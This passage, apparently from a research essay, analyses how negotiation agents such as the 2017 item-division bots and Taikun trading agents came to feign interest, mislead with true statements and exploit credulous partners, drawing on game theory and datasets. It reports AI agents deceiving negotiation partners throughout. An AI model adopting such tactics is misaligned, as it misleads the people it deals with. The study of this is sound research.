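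Reward training also changes the network's probabilities, and small gains can accumulate. An opening with a probability of 2% would come up in about 80 of the 4,086 practice conversations, and training would make it more common if those conversations went well. The combined system draws its ten candidates from the network after these changes, so the tenfold limit does not apply when comparing it with the original imitation model. The printed example comes from the combined system, so the tactic could have become common at either stage.

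By one measure, planning with rollouts moved the bots' choices much further from human ones than reward training did. Lewis and colleagues took 2,083 different messages that people had written in the test conversations and had each system rank them as possible next messages. They then looked up the rank of the message the person had actually sent. On average, it ranked 522nd with the imitation model, 518th with the reward-trained model, 844th with rollouts, and 860th with both methods. They point out that the lower ranks need not mean worse language, because a bot with a different strategy would also choose different messages.

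### Requests for worthless items in the human data

The public copy of the 2017 data records both players' values for every conversation, so readers can see that some people asked for things they did not want. The table compares four conversations between crowd workers with the bot's.

| Opening player | Values (points each) | Opening | What the opening player received | Scores (opening player – partner) |
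|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 1 book at 0, 2 hats at 5, 3 balls at 0 | Asks for the hats and offers the rest | 2 hats | 10 – 8 |
| Crowd worker | 2 books at 5, 3 hats at 0, 2 balls at 0 | Asks for both books and a ball | 2 books, 1 ball | 10 – 7 |
| Crowd worker | 1 book at 2, 1 hat at 8, 3 balls at 0 | Asks for the hat, the book and a ball | 1 hat, 2 balls | 8 – 5 |
| Crowd worker (Player A) | 3 books at 0, 1 hat at 8, 2 balls at 1 | Professes a love of basketball and reading | 1 hat | 8 – 7 |
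| Combined bot | 4 books at 0, 2 hats at 5, 1 ball at 0 | Asks for everything except the ball | 2 hats | 10 – 6 |

The first worker, in a record on Hugging Face, was in almost the same position as the bot, with two hats worth 5 points each and nothing else of value. The worker remarked on the sunny weather, asked politely for the hats, offered everything else and scored 10. An honest opening can therefore earn the maximum, though the worker's partner had less to lose, since the two hats were worth 2 points in total to them, compared with 4 for the worker who faced the bot.

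In another record on Hugging Face, the second worker asked for a ball worth nothing to them and kept it rather than conceding it later, so this was not feigned interest as defined here. It looks more like carelessness or a wish to have more things, and the partner lost a point because of it. Anyone counting requests for worthless items would have to check what happened to the items afterwards.

In the third conversation, also from Hugging Face, the request backfired. The partner seems to have believed that the worker wanted a ball, and offered two but kept the book, which was worth 2 points to the worker. The worker agreed. If the partner had kept the two balls, which were worth 2 points each to the partner, the partner would have scored 9 instead of 5 and the worker's score would have been the same.

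Player A, the worker from the example on Hugging Face's dataset card, comes closest to the tactic that the bots supposedly discovered. Player B answered "no" to the remark about basketball and reading, so evidently took it as a bid. If it was one, it is a clearer example of feigned interest than the bot's, because greed would explain why the bot demanded everything but not why Player A left out the hat, which was worth far more to Player A than anything else.

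Four conversations that were not chosen at random cannot show how common feigned interest was. But in them, crowd workers sometimes asked for items worth nothing to them, so the bots had examples of at least the opening move to copy. The claim that nobody had demonstrated the tactic is therefore too strong, unless it refers to the intention behind the move.

### Laboratory studies of people

Psychologists described this tactic long before the bots appeared. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) studied issues on which both sides want the same outcome without realising it. For example, an employer and a recruit might both prefer the same office. One can pretend to want a different office, then concede and ask for something in return.

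In simulated negotiations, participants misrepresented their preferences 28% of the time. Some misstated what they wanted, while others said nothing about their real preference when the other side happened to offer it. The tactic was more common among self-interested people and less common when both sides had recognised their shared interest. It led to favourable outcomes.

The 28% figure is strong evidence that ordinary people feign interest without much prompting, but it does not carry over directly to the crowd workers. The simulation included an issue on which the two sides agreed, which makes the tactic possible, whereas a player in the item-division game does not mind losing a worthless item. The crowd workers were also paid a few cents for a quick conversation.

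In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) worked out how a liar could get the most from a negotiation while still appearing fair. People tend to assume that the other side wants exactly what they want, so that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A liar can exploit this well-known bias by claiming to have the same preferences as the other person, a tactic Gratch and colleagues call the fixed-pie lie.

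In their example, two people divide a basket of three apples and three oranges. One person values every piece of fruit at $5. The other wants only the apples, at $10 each. If both are honest, a fair deal gives the first person all the oranges and one apple, and the second person two apples, so that each gets $20 worth. If the second person instead claims to like all the fruit equally, taking the three apples and leaving the three oranges looks like an even split at $15 each. The first person does get $15 worth, but the liar gets $30 worth.

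In a test of the fixed-pie lie, 75 people recruited online each read a conversation about dividing fruit and imagined being one of the negotiators. Everyone saw the same final offer, but the opponent's stated preferences differed. After the lie, 88% accepted the offer, compared with 58% when the opponent had been honest and 56% when the opponent had revealed nothing. Participants rated the offer's fairness at 3.7 out of 5 after the lie and 2.8 after honesty, because they could see that the honest opponent was keeping most of the extra value. They trusted the liar about as much as the honest opponent.

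This is the best available reason to think that feigned interest could have helped the bot. The worker might have found the deal less attractive after learning that the bot wanted only the hats and would score a full 10. But each group had only about 25 people, they had no real stake in the outcome, and the opponent they read about explicitly misstated its preferences, while the bot only made an offer.

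The analysis also shows why lying early is risky. For negotiations over five issues, Gratch and colleagues compared all 14,400 combinations of the two sides' rankings and found that the lie never did worse than honesty, provided the liar already knew what the other side wanted. Without this knowledge, someone who pretends to want apples may find that the other side is happy to give them up, and end up with apples they don't want. Something like this happened to the crowd worker who asked for a ball and received two. The 2017 bot also made its demand before the other player had written anything, so it could not have based the demand on their preferences.

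### Labelled strategies and self-reported lies

Other collections of human negotiations record more than the messages. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,030 conversations in which two people play campsite neighbours and divide three extra packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player is given a random ranking of the three items, and a package of the top item is worth 5 points, the second 4 and the third 3. Before negotiating, players watched a tutorial that encouraged them to start with high offers, and they wrote down reasons for their assigned preferences. They received $2 plus about 8 cents a point, so they had a stronger incentive to bargain well than the 2017 workers did.

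Three annotators labelled the strategies in 396 of these conversations, which contain 4,615 messages. None of the nine labels is for lying. The two most common labels are for small talk (1,054 messages) and a player's own need for an item (964 messages). People argued for what they needed about five times as often as they told the other side that they did not need something (196 messages).

Such labels can miss apparent feigned interest, as in the paper's sample conversation. One player ranks food first and water last, and wrote beforehand that "We don't drink water that often". When the other player asks for water, this player replies that it is "a little important to us too" and suggests more food in return, then offers all the water for all the food. This looks a lot like feigned interest, but the annotators labelled the message as coordination, which counts as cooperative behaviour. They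 applied this label somewhat inconsistently, with an agreement score of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The statement about water was not exactly false, either, since water was worth 3 points a package to that player and so was a little important. Even with the players' values on record, it is debatable whether they were misleading each other. Their stories are even harder to check. A player randomly assigned a preference for food can write that there are children on the trip, and this could be an invention, a memory or part of the role.

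In these conversations, two ways of pushing hard, pleading other people's needs and complaining about fairness, were associated with lower scores for both players, though the correlation doesn't show that they caused the lower scores. Chawla and colleagues warn that deception and misrepresentation may "creep into" systems trained on human negotiations, as the copying account would predict.

Peskov and colleagues (2020) recorded intentions directly by having players in twelve games of Diplomacy mark whether each private message they sent while negotiating contained a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which uses these games to test a lie detector, reports 80 lies in a sample of 1,000 messages (8%), and 59 among 344 messages whose negotiation content experts had annotated (17%). Lies about the moves players would make, the kind closest to a bargaining ploy, accounted for less than 1.7% of all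 messages.

So in a game known for betrayal, people still marked most of their messages as truthful. But even a low rate per message may be enough for a model to learn deception. If an imitation model reproduced lies about moves in 1.7% of its messages, a planner that drew ten candidate messages would have at least one such lie to choose from about 16% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with the 28% in the laboratory, because a negotiation contains many messages and counts as deceptive if even one is misleading.

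Self-reporting is also imperfect, because players can forget to mark a lie and may not think of misleading someone with a true statement as lying. But the marks give the sender's own account of whether a message was honest, which the 2017 transcripts lack.

### A count that could separate the accounts

Without such an account, a transcript cannot show why someone asked for a worthless item. A worker who did so may have been preparing a concession, following the usual advice to start high, or misreading the list. Conceding the item later doesn't reveal the motive either, because any sensible negotiator who starts with a large demand will give up the least valuable items first. An honest bargainer who opens high and one who feigns interest can therefore send identical messages. Outside readers' judgments would help only partly. Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate 60 conversations by language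 models for deceptiveness, 15 of them from the item-division game, but such ratings measure how a conversation looks to someone else.

Counting cases in the human data could still settle whether the behaviour was common enough for the bots to have copied it. For each player with at least one type of item worthless to them, the count would record whether they asked for it, whether they later gave it up, and whether their first demand left out something more valuable. The third check would separate cases like Player A's from plain greed. A program can read the values and final divisions in the public data. Only the demands require interpretation, because people write things like "the rest" and "everything else".

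The next step would be to repeat the count for the imitation model and the bots trained or steered by reward, using the same scenarios. The table shows the pattern each account predicts for the rate of feigned interest. The last row adds the possibility that the imitation model asks for worthless items by mistake.

| Account | Crowd workers | Imitation model | With rollouts alone | After reward training |
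|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Common | About as common as in people | Little change | Little change |
| Selection | Occasional | Occasional | Up to ten times as common | Higher |
| Discovery | Practically absent | Practically absent | Still rare | Common |
| Mistakes that pay off | Rare | More common than in people | Higher | Higher |

The human data could also show whether the tactic improves a negotiator's score. The 5,808 conversations cover only 2,236 scenarios, so on average between two and three pairs of workers negotiated over the same items with the same values. One could compare workers who asked for an item that was worthless to them with workers who had the same values but did not ask for it. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who make large demands may be tougher negotiators in other ways. An experiment would avoid this problem by randomly giving the bot one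 of two fixed opening messages, either the demand for everything except the ball or an honest request for the hats, and then letting it negotiate with people as usual. If the honest opening scored just as well, the printed conversation would not meet the working definition of deception, because the bot would have gained nothing from any false belief about the books.

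## What game theory predicts about honest and deceptive talk

Whether the bot gained anything by asking for books it didn't value depends on how its partner responded. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that carry no penalty, commit nobody to anything, and change the outcome only through what the listener does next. Nearly everything players type in the item-division game is cheap talk. A player loses no points by claiming to want the books, since only the final division counts towards the score.

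### When free messages carry information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company that wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

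Often the two sides' interests overlap only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this case. In its simplest version, a sender knows a number *θ*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver hears the sender's message and picks an action *y*. The receiver loses (*y* − *θ*)², so it wants the action to match the number. The sender loses (*y* − *θ* − *b*)², so it wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed bias *b*.

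Exact reports aren't credible in this model. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add *b* to every one. A receiver who knew this would subtract *b*, the sender would then add more, and so on. Rough reports can be credible because they don't let the sender exaggerate by a small amount. With a bias of 0.1, the sender can credibly report whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is 0.25 would like an action of 0.35. The honest report leads to 0.15, which is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is, so the sender has no reason to lie.

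A sender with bias *b* can credibly distinguish at most *N* ranges, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a bias of 0.05 allows three ranges and a bias of 0.1 allows two. At 0.25 or more there is only one range, so the messages carry no information.

Game theory's predictions about talk concern equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. This equilibrium exists even when both sides want exactly the same thing, because the sender gains nothing by sending informative messages to a receiver who ignores them.

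In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, talk can't improve on babbling, which means sending messages that carry no information. If a message helped the receiver choose better, it would hurt the sender, who would then do better to send noise (Crawford, 2019, *Deceived while Rational?*). Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, states that every equilibrium of such a game gives the players the same payoffs as babbling.

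### Where the item-division game falls

A small change to the scoring can move the item-division game from one extreme to the other. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, who trained language models under different versions of the scoring, set each player's reward to

*R* = *X* + *wY*

where *X* is the player's own item score, *Y* is the partner's, and *w* is a weight between −1 and 1. At *w* = 1 both players want the highest combined score, so each has every reason to reveal their values. At *w* = −1 the game is zero-sum. A player who could see both value lists would then refuse any deal that left them behind, because failing to agree gives both players zero.

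The original game has *w* = 0 and lies between the two, since the players share an interest in reaching a deal but compete for the items they both want.

The game also has several types of item, which may make honest talk easier than in the one-number model. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. Praising both is useless, since any seller would do it. But the seller earns the same from either sale, so the buyer can believe a report of which product is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Something similar may hold in the item-division game. The values on each list add up to 10, so a player who claims the hat is worth a lot also implies the other items are worth less.

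### A trick that works until the partner expects it

A smaller version of the game, with three items, shows how feigning interest could benefit a player. Player A values the hat at 5, the ball at 5 and the book at 0. Player B values them at 4, 4 and 2. If both speak honestly, a natural deal gives one player the hat, the other the ball, and B the book as well, so A scores 5 and B scores 6.

Now suppose A insists on the book, then reluctantly gives it up and asks for something in return. If B answers every concession with one of its own, B gives up its claim to the second big item. A takes the hat and the ball and scores 10, while B gets the book and scores 2.

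| Outcome | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest talk: one big item each, book to B | 5 | 6 |
| The trick works: hat and ball to A, book to B | 10 | 2 |
| B calls the bluff: one big item each, book to A | 5 | 4 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

B makes a poor trade here, giving up 4 points to get 2. Even if B believed that A wanted the book, B would do better to let A have it. The trick therefore works only on a partner who counts concessions rather than points. Such partners are plausible, since many people in the fruit experiment by Gratch and colleagues accepted a lopsided offer once a lie had made it look even.

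The honest deal and the deal after the trick are both Pareto-optimal, and the second has the higher combined score, 12 to 11. A high rate of Pareto-optimal deals is therefore not evidence that a bot negotiates honestly.

A gains nothing from the trick once B expects it. B then knows that A would ask for the book whatever it was worth to A, so B learns nothing from the request and has no reason to give anything in return when A withdraws it. B holds out for one of the big items, and the scores go back to 5 and 6. This also hurts honest players. Someone who really wants the book can no longer get anything for giving it up, because B can't tell that concession from a fake one.

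Between these cases, what matters is the mix of partners. Suppose a fraction *p* of them fall for the trick, a fraction *q* get annoyed and walk away, and the rest ignore it and settle on the honest deal. A's average score is then

10*p* + 5(1 − *p* − *q*) = 5 + 5(*p* − *q*)

The trick benefits the learner whenever more partners fall for it than walk away. A frozen simulated partner can't learn to expect the trick, so *p* stays the same however often the learner tries it. If that partner also rarely walks away, as in 2017, the trick will work better in training than it does with people.

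People don't always discount what they hear as much as the theory predicts. Before D-Day, the Allies set up a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The two sides' interests were close to opposed, so the Germans should have ignored it, but they concentrated their defences on Calais. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains this by proposing that listeners start from the literal meaning of a message and then think only a few steps ahead. In its model, fully rational players exploit those who reason this way but, in some of the main cases, are not fooled themselves.

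Crawford also describes a laboratory experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number, and the receiver then chose one. The receiver did best by matching the true number, while the sender wanted the choice to be higher by 0, 1 or 2. When their interests matched, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. With a difference of 2, theory allows only babbling, yet the senders' reports still rose with the true number and the receivers trusted them too much. The reports conveyed less information as the players' interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel had predicted. Some people who bargain with a bot are therefore likely to believe it even when they have good reason not to.

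### What self-play guarantees

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, suitable self-play algorithms converge to a policy that no opponent can beat on average, if the game is balanced and the agent has enough computing power. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) credits this guarantee for the success of self-play without human examples in chess, Go and poker. The guarantee also holds against human opponents because it doesn't depend on the opponent playing like the agent's practice partner.

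The guarantee often applies to an agent's average behaviour over training, not to its latest version. Garrido-Merchán demonstrates this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each simulated player chose the best reply to the other's record so far. After 20,000 rounds, each had played heads 50.25% of the time, close to the 50% that no opponent can exploit. But in any single round each player's choice was certain, so an opponent who knew it could have won every time.

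The 2017 scheme would not have qualified even in a zero-sum game, because its learner only had to respond well to one frozen partner.

Once cooperation matters, the guarantee fails for a different reason. There are many ways to cooperate, and they work only if both sides use the same one. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally could say "swordfish" to mean that her ability is high and "sauerkraut" to mean that it is low, as long as the company understood her. Two copies of an agent can settle on any such code, and separately trained pairs will generally settle on different ones, however long they practice. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom even if another rule would work just as well among copies of itself.

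Learners can also settle on a convention that is worse for everyone. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Garrido-Merchán calculates that, under one standard learning rule, hunters who occasionally make mistakes end up hunting hares almost all the time as the mistakes become rare. Openness in a negotiation may carry a similar risk. Two candid players can find the best trades, but a candid player facing a guarded one may do worse than if both had been guarded.

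### What a human anchor does to an imitated habit

One way to keep an agent close to human conventions is to penalise it for leaving them. Jacob and colleagues did this for planning in games by comparing the agent's behaviour with an anchor policy, a model trained to imitate people. Cicero's planning algorithm uses such a penalty too, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The agent chooses its probabilities *π*(*a*) to maximise

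Σ *π*(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − *λ* Σ *π*(*a*) log[*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)]

Here *τ*(*a*) is the probability that the anchor policy gives to action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the average score that follows it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the agent behaves exactly like the anchor and grows as the two diverge. The number *λ* sets how strongly divergence is penalized.

The best policy follows from a short argument. Imagine moving a sliver of probability from one action to another. At the best policy no such move can help, so the quantity *Q*(*a*) − *λ* log[*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)] must be the same for every action the agent uses. Calling that shared value *c* and rearranging gives *π*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) × exp[(*Q*(*a*) − *c*) / *λ*]. Since *c* is the same for all actions, it only makes the probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

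*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) / *λ*)

The new probability is therefore proportional to the human probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value.

Suppose people feign interest in 2% of their openings, and doing so is worth 2 points more than the alternatives. In the example with the hat and ball, feigning interest would gain that much if 40% of partners fell for it and none walked away. With *λ* = 1, the odds of 2 to 98 grow by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and feigned interest rises to 13% of openings. With *λ* = 0.5, the factor is exp(4), or about 55, and the share rises to 53%. The table adds a much rarer habit and one that people never show.

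| *λ* | Human rate 2% | Human rate 0.01% | Human rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.07% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 23% | 0 |

This is a simple version of the selection account. A habit that doesn't affect the score stays at its human rate, and one that lowers the score becomes rarer. A very rare habit needs a very large advantage to become common. At *λ* = 1, a habit with a human rate of 0.01% would have to add about 9.2 points to the score to reach a share of one half, and the maximum score is 10.

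The calculation treats the habit's value as fixed, but that value depends on the partner. If every partner falls for the trick with the book, the habit earns 5 extra points, and at *λ* = 1 it grows from 2% to 75%. It stays at 2% if every partner expects the trick and settles on the honest deal, because it then earns nothing extra. The formula is also only a rough guide to the 2017 bots, which were trained with occasional imitation updates instead of an explicit penalty.

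Economists sometimes add a penalty for lying to models of cheap talk, and an anchor trained on dialogue from mostly honest people may have a similar effect. But the anchor penalises unusual statements, whether or not they are false. It barely penalises a lie that people tell all the time, and can penalise a truthful statement much more if people rarely make it.

### New tactics from familiar words

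The last column of the table seems to rule out the discovery account for any agent with an anchor, since zero times any factor is still zero. This is correct for a single fixed action and nearly correct for very rare actions, because planners usually consider only a sample of the possible moves. The planning system that Bakhtin and colleagues built on drew its candidate moves from a trained network and needed an additional search to find others.

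A bargaining tactic, though, is usually a sequence of messages. People in the transcripts ask for books, give up books and ask for something in return, so a model trained to imitate them will give each of these moves a reasonable probability. If each has a probability of 0.3 given the moves before it, the full sequence has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%, even if nobody in the transcripts ever combined the three as a ploy. Reward training can then strengthen this sequence just as it would strengthen a tactic copied directly from the transcripts.

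The penalty does little to prevent this. It adds up how unusual each word in a conversation is given what came before, so a new tactic made of ordinary messages can keep the penalty small. The penalty also doesn't depend on a message's purpose. "I want the book" is an ordinary sentence that misleads only when the book is worthless to the speaker. An anchor that models people accurately and takes account of their private values would give the sentence a low probability in that situation. An anchor that matched requests to values poorly, as the 2017 network may have done, would give it a higher probability and therefore a smaller penalty.

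Finding no examples of a tactic in the human data is therefore good evidence that the agent didn't copy it, but only if the count covers the whole tactic, including the speaker's values. Even then, it doesn't show that the agent had to invent much.

### Whether training finds what pays

Game theory can identify when deception would benefit a speaker, but not whether a particular training run will produce it. Learning agents also don't always reach the equilibria the theory describes. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) found learners that exceed the bound on informative messages, which Garrido-Merchán calls "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed".

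In this study, a simple reward-trained sender played the Crawford and Sobel game with a receiver that always knew the sender's current strategy and responded as well as possible. When the two shared a goal, learning led to informative messages even if the messages meant nothing at the start. In the main version of the model, any stable outcome delivered at least 98% of the benefit that full honesty could have added. When the sender was biased, no stable outcome existed, and even the equilibria that Crawford and Sobel had described were unstable. In simulations, the sender kept inflating its reports of the lower numbers and the receiver kept adjusting. Meanwhile, the messages carried enough information for both sides to do better than in the best equilibrium. Because the strategies never settled, the equilibrium limit on communication did not apply.

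Reward alone led the sender to inflate its reports, since it had no human examples to copy. The inflated reports did not deceive the receiver for long, because the receiver knew the sender's strategy at every step. A partner that adjusts more slowly, or not at all, would have been easier to mislead.

An agent can also miss a ploy that would raise its score because it never tries it. Suppose the ploy with the book would earn 5 extra points, but the imitation model uses it in only 1 conversation in 10,000. If that rate stayed the same, the ploy would have about a 66% chance of never appearing in the 4,086 practice conversations of the 2017 reward training. In a second run with different random choices, the agent might try it within the first hour.

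## Agents that learned to mislead without human dialogue

An agent that has never seen human dialogue cannot have copied a misleading tactic from a transcript. Researchers have trained such agents to trade, divide goods, play poker and make agreements in Diplomacy. People can still influence these agents, for example by deciding which sentences an agent may use and how its practice partner reacts to them.

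### A trading game with three extra sentences

Efstathiou and Lemon (2014), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, trained an agent to play Taikun, a two-player trading game they designed. The agent needs four wheat and five rocks to win, while its opponent needs four wheat and five sheep. Both start with one of each resource. Each round begins with a hidden random change that gives each player two units of a resource or takes one away. The agent then offers a one-for-one trade or does nothing. The opponent answers "OK" or "No", then makes its own offer.

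The agent sees only its own resources and whose turn it is. With 0 to 19 units of each resource, that makes 20 × 20 × 20 × 2 = 16,000 possible states. In each state it has seven actions, which are the six possible trades and doing nothing. A win earns 1,000 points, a draw 500 and a loss −100. The training method, SARSA, keeps a table with an estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* in every state *s*, and corrects the estimate after each move:

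*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, *α* sets the size of the correction, and *γ* is a discount of 0.9. A move's value rises if it tends to lead to states from which the agent wins, even though the reward comes only at the end of the game.

The opponent follows fixed rules. It never asks for rocks or accepts them, and it gives away a needed resource only when it has more than enough of it. An agent that acts at random wins 32% of games against it. After 1.5 million training games, the trained agent won 49.5% of 20,000 test games and the opponent won 45.6%.

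Efstathiou and Lemon then gave the agent three more actions: saying "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" or "I really need sheep". They programmed the opponent to treat these announcements as true and try to obstruct the agent. After "I really need rock", the opponent becomes less likely to give rock and more likely to give wheat or sheep. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations*, Efstathiou (2016) reports that each announcement lowers the chance of giving the named resource by 5 percentage points and raises the chance for each of the other two by 2.5 points.

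With the announcements, the agent won 59.2% of games, up 9.7 points, and the opponent won 39.8%. The gain reported in the abstract, 15.47% of games, is the change in the gap between the two players' win rates.

### Misleading with true statements

The agent hardly ever lied. In the 20,000 test games, it announced 87,123 times that it needed rock and 68,974 times that it needed wheat, and it did need both to win. It announced only 18 times that it needed sheep, which it did not need. The true announcements helped the agent because the opponent held back the named resource and handed over others, including sheep, which the opponent itself needed. The agent could then offer the sheep in exchange for rock.

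This is close to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. An opponent that hears "I really need rock" correctly concludes that the speaker needs rock. Its only mistake is treating wheat as safe to give away.

Training ended differently in *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, where Efstathiou and Lemon used a simpler version of the learning method. Their agent often falsely claimed to need sheep, and its win rate rose from 49.2% to 55.6%. Efstathiou also found that two agents trained on the same number of games could develop different habits, with one mostly announcing rock and the other relying more on the false claim about sheep. The reward depends only on who wins, not on whether announcements are true, so chance can decide which habit an agent acquires.

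The opponent's credulity mattered much more. In an earlier version of the experiment, changes in the opponent's willingness to trade carried over from one game to the next instead of resetting. The agent with announcements won 88.7% of test games, compared with 51.0% for the agent without them. The same three sentences therefore added about 38 percentage points to the win rate, compared with about 10 in the later version. The opponent's rules and the learning method also differed slightly between versions, so the reset may not explain the whole difference.

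The designers therefore supplied both the sentences and an opponent that was misled by them, and the agent learned which sentences to use and when. In one experiment, Efstathiou allowed only one announcement per game during the exploratory part of training. The agent learned to make its announcements mainly in the first few rounds, when a misled opponent has the most time left to make bad trades.

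### Penalties for getting caught

Efstathiou and Lemon also gave the opponent a chance of noticing each announcement, and this chance grew with every announcement in the same game. The table shows the later results from the thesis, where training ran longer than in the first paper.

| Opponent's response to a detected announcement | Initial chance of detection | Agent wins | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
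| Agent has no announcements | – | 49.5% | 45.6% |
| None, because it never notices | 0 | 59.2% | 39.8% |
| Stops trading for the rest of the game | 5% | 51.8% | 45.6% |
| Stops trading for the rest of the game | 10% | 50.9% | 46.3% |
| Wins at once | 10% | 49.7% | 46.2% |

A 10% risk of losing a trading partner removed most of the benefit of making announcements. *Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (2014) reports that the agent won an additional 4.5% of games at this risk. That figure matches the gap between the agent and its opponent, which was already 3.9 points without announcements. The agent's win rate was only 1.4 points higher than that of an agent that made no announcements.

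When detection meant instant defeat, the trained agent made no announcements in 20,000 games. In the first paper, by contrast, the agent had trained for only 350,000 games. It still falsely claimed to need sheep about once a game, and it won just 36.1% of the time. It would have done better by making no announcements, but it had not trained enough to learn this. An agent can therefore have a deceptive habit that hurts its results, so finding such a habit doesn't prove that deception helped it.

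Efstathiou also tested an opponent that looks for contradictions, such as when an agent says it needs wheat and then gives wheat away. The agent trained on the gullible opponent had never practised against this one, and it won fewer games when a contradiction meant instant defeat.

People seemed harder to exploit than the gullible program. Ten students each played three games against the agent with announcements and three against the agent without them. The announcing agent won 15 of its 30 games, and the other agent won 16. Seven students thought the announcing agent sometimes lied, and two thought it always did. Luck plays a large part in Taikun, so 30 games per agent are far too few to rule out an advantage of 10 points.

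Agents could sometimes do well without deception. In a later version based on the board game Catan, the opponent became less willing to give up a resource the agent asked for and more willing to give up one it offered. An agent that could ask for things it didn't need and offer things it didn't have won 36.2% of games after training. An agent restricted to sincere offers did almost as well, winning 35.8%, while a hand-written honest strategy won 25.3%. The restricted agent had learned to influence the opponent's picture of what it wanted without making false offers. It offered resources that it needed and already held, because the opponent then gave them up more easily.

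### Agents that invent their own signals

Unlike the traders, which had ready-made English sentences, the agents in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) were given no words. They played a version of the item-division game with peppers, cherries and strawberries, and both agents kept learning. An agent could propose an exact division, which was binding if the other agent accepted it. It could also send strings of arbitrary symbols, which had no meaning at the start and did not commit the sender to anything.

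When agents could communicate only through the symbols, each still chose a division at every turn, but its partner had to decide whether to accept it without seeing it. An agent could in principle use the symbols to promise one division and then choose another.

Self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were worth to them. Each tried to take everything, and using symbols they reached 75% of the highest possible combined score, slightly less than the 77% they reached without communication. When both agents were instead rewarded for their combined score, they reached 99% using symbols.

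To check what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess each agent's item values from them. Guessing without any information would be right 20% of the time. For the self-interested pairs, the program got 21% of the first agent's values right and 25% of the second's. For the pairs with a shared reward, it got 81% of the second agent's values right but only 26% of the first's, because the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

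The self-interested agents exchanged symbols that meant nothing, so they were neither deceiving each other nor being honest. An agent can only lie to a listener that takes its messages seriously, and these agents had no history of truthful messages to exploit. The 2017 bots didn't face this obstacle because their practice partner had already learned from people to take requests seriously.

When self-interested agents could see each other's proposals, they learned to bargain. On average, the first agent's opening demand was worth 0.24 more to it than the final deal, on a scale where 1 is the most it could get, and the second agent's was worth 0.18 more. In one printed negotiation, the first agent asks for four units of an item of which only one exists, then drops the request on its next turn. The request was probably a mistake, because both agents would have scored zero if the other had accepted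 it. Still, the results show that agents can learn to start high and concede without any human examples. The same pattern in a transcript from the 2017 bots is therefore not enough to show that they copied it from people.

Some of these agents also learned whom they could exploit. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent in a community of ten, only one of which valued the combined score. When the selfish agent went first and could make proposals, it took 81% of its highest possible score from this generous partner. When name tags also let it identify this partner, it took 96%, without needing to mislead anyone.

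### How far interests can diverge

Cao and colleagues explain the meaningless symbols by citing Crawford and Sobel, whose theory they say predicts no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That overstates the theory, which allows rough but credible reports when the conflict is small. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes similar communication failures in social dilemmas, where selfish behaviour benefits each agent but hurts the group.

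In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) varied the degree of conflict between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees its target on a circle and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point. The receiver's own target lies at a fixed angle from the sender's, and each agent wants the chosen point to be close to its own target. At 0° they want the same thing, and at 180° one agent's gain is the other's loss.

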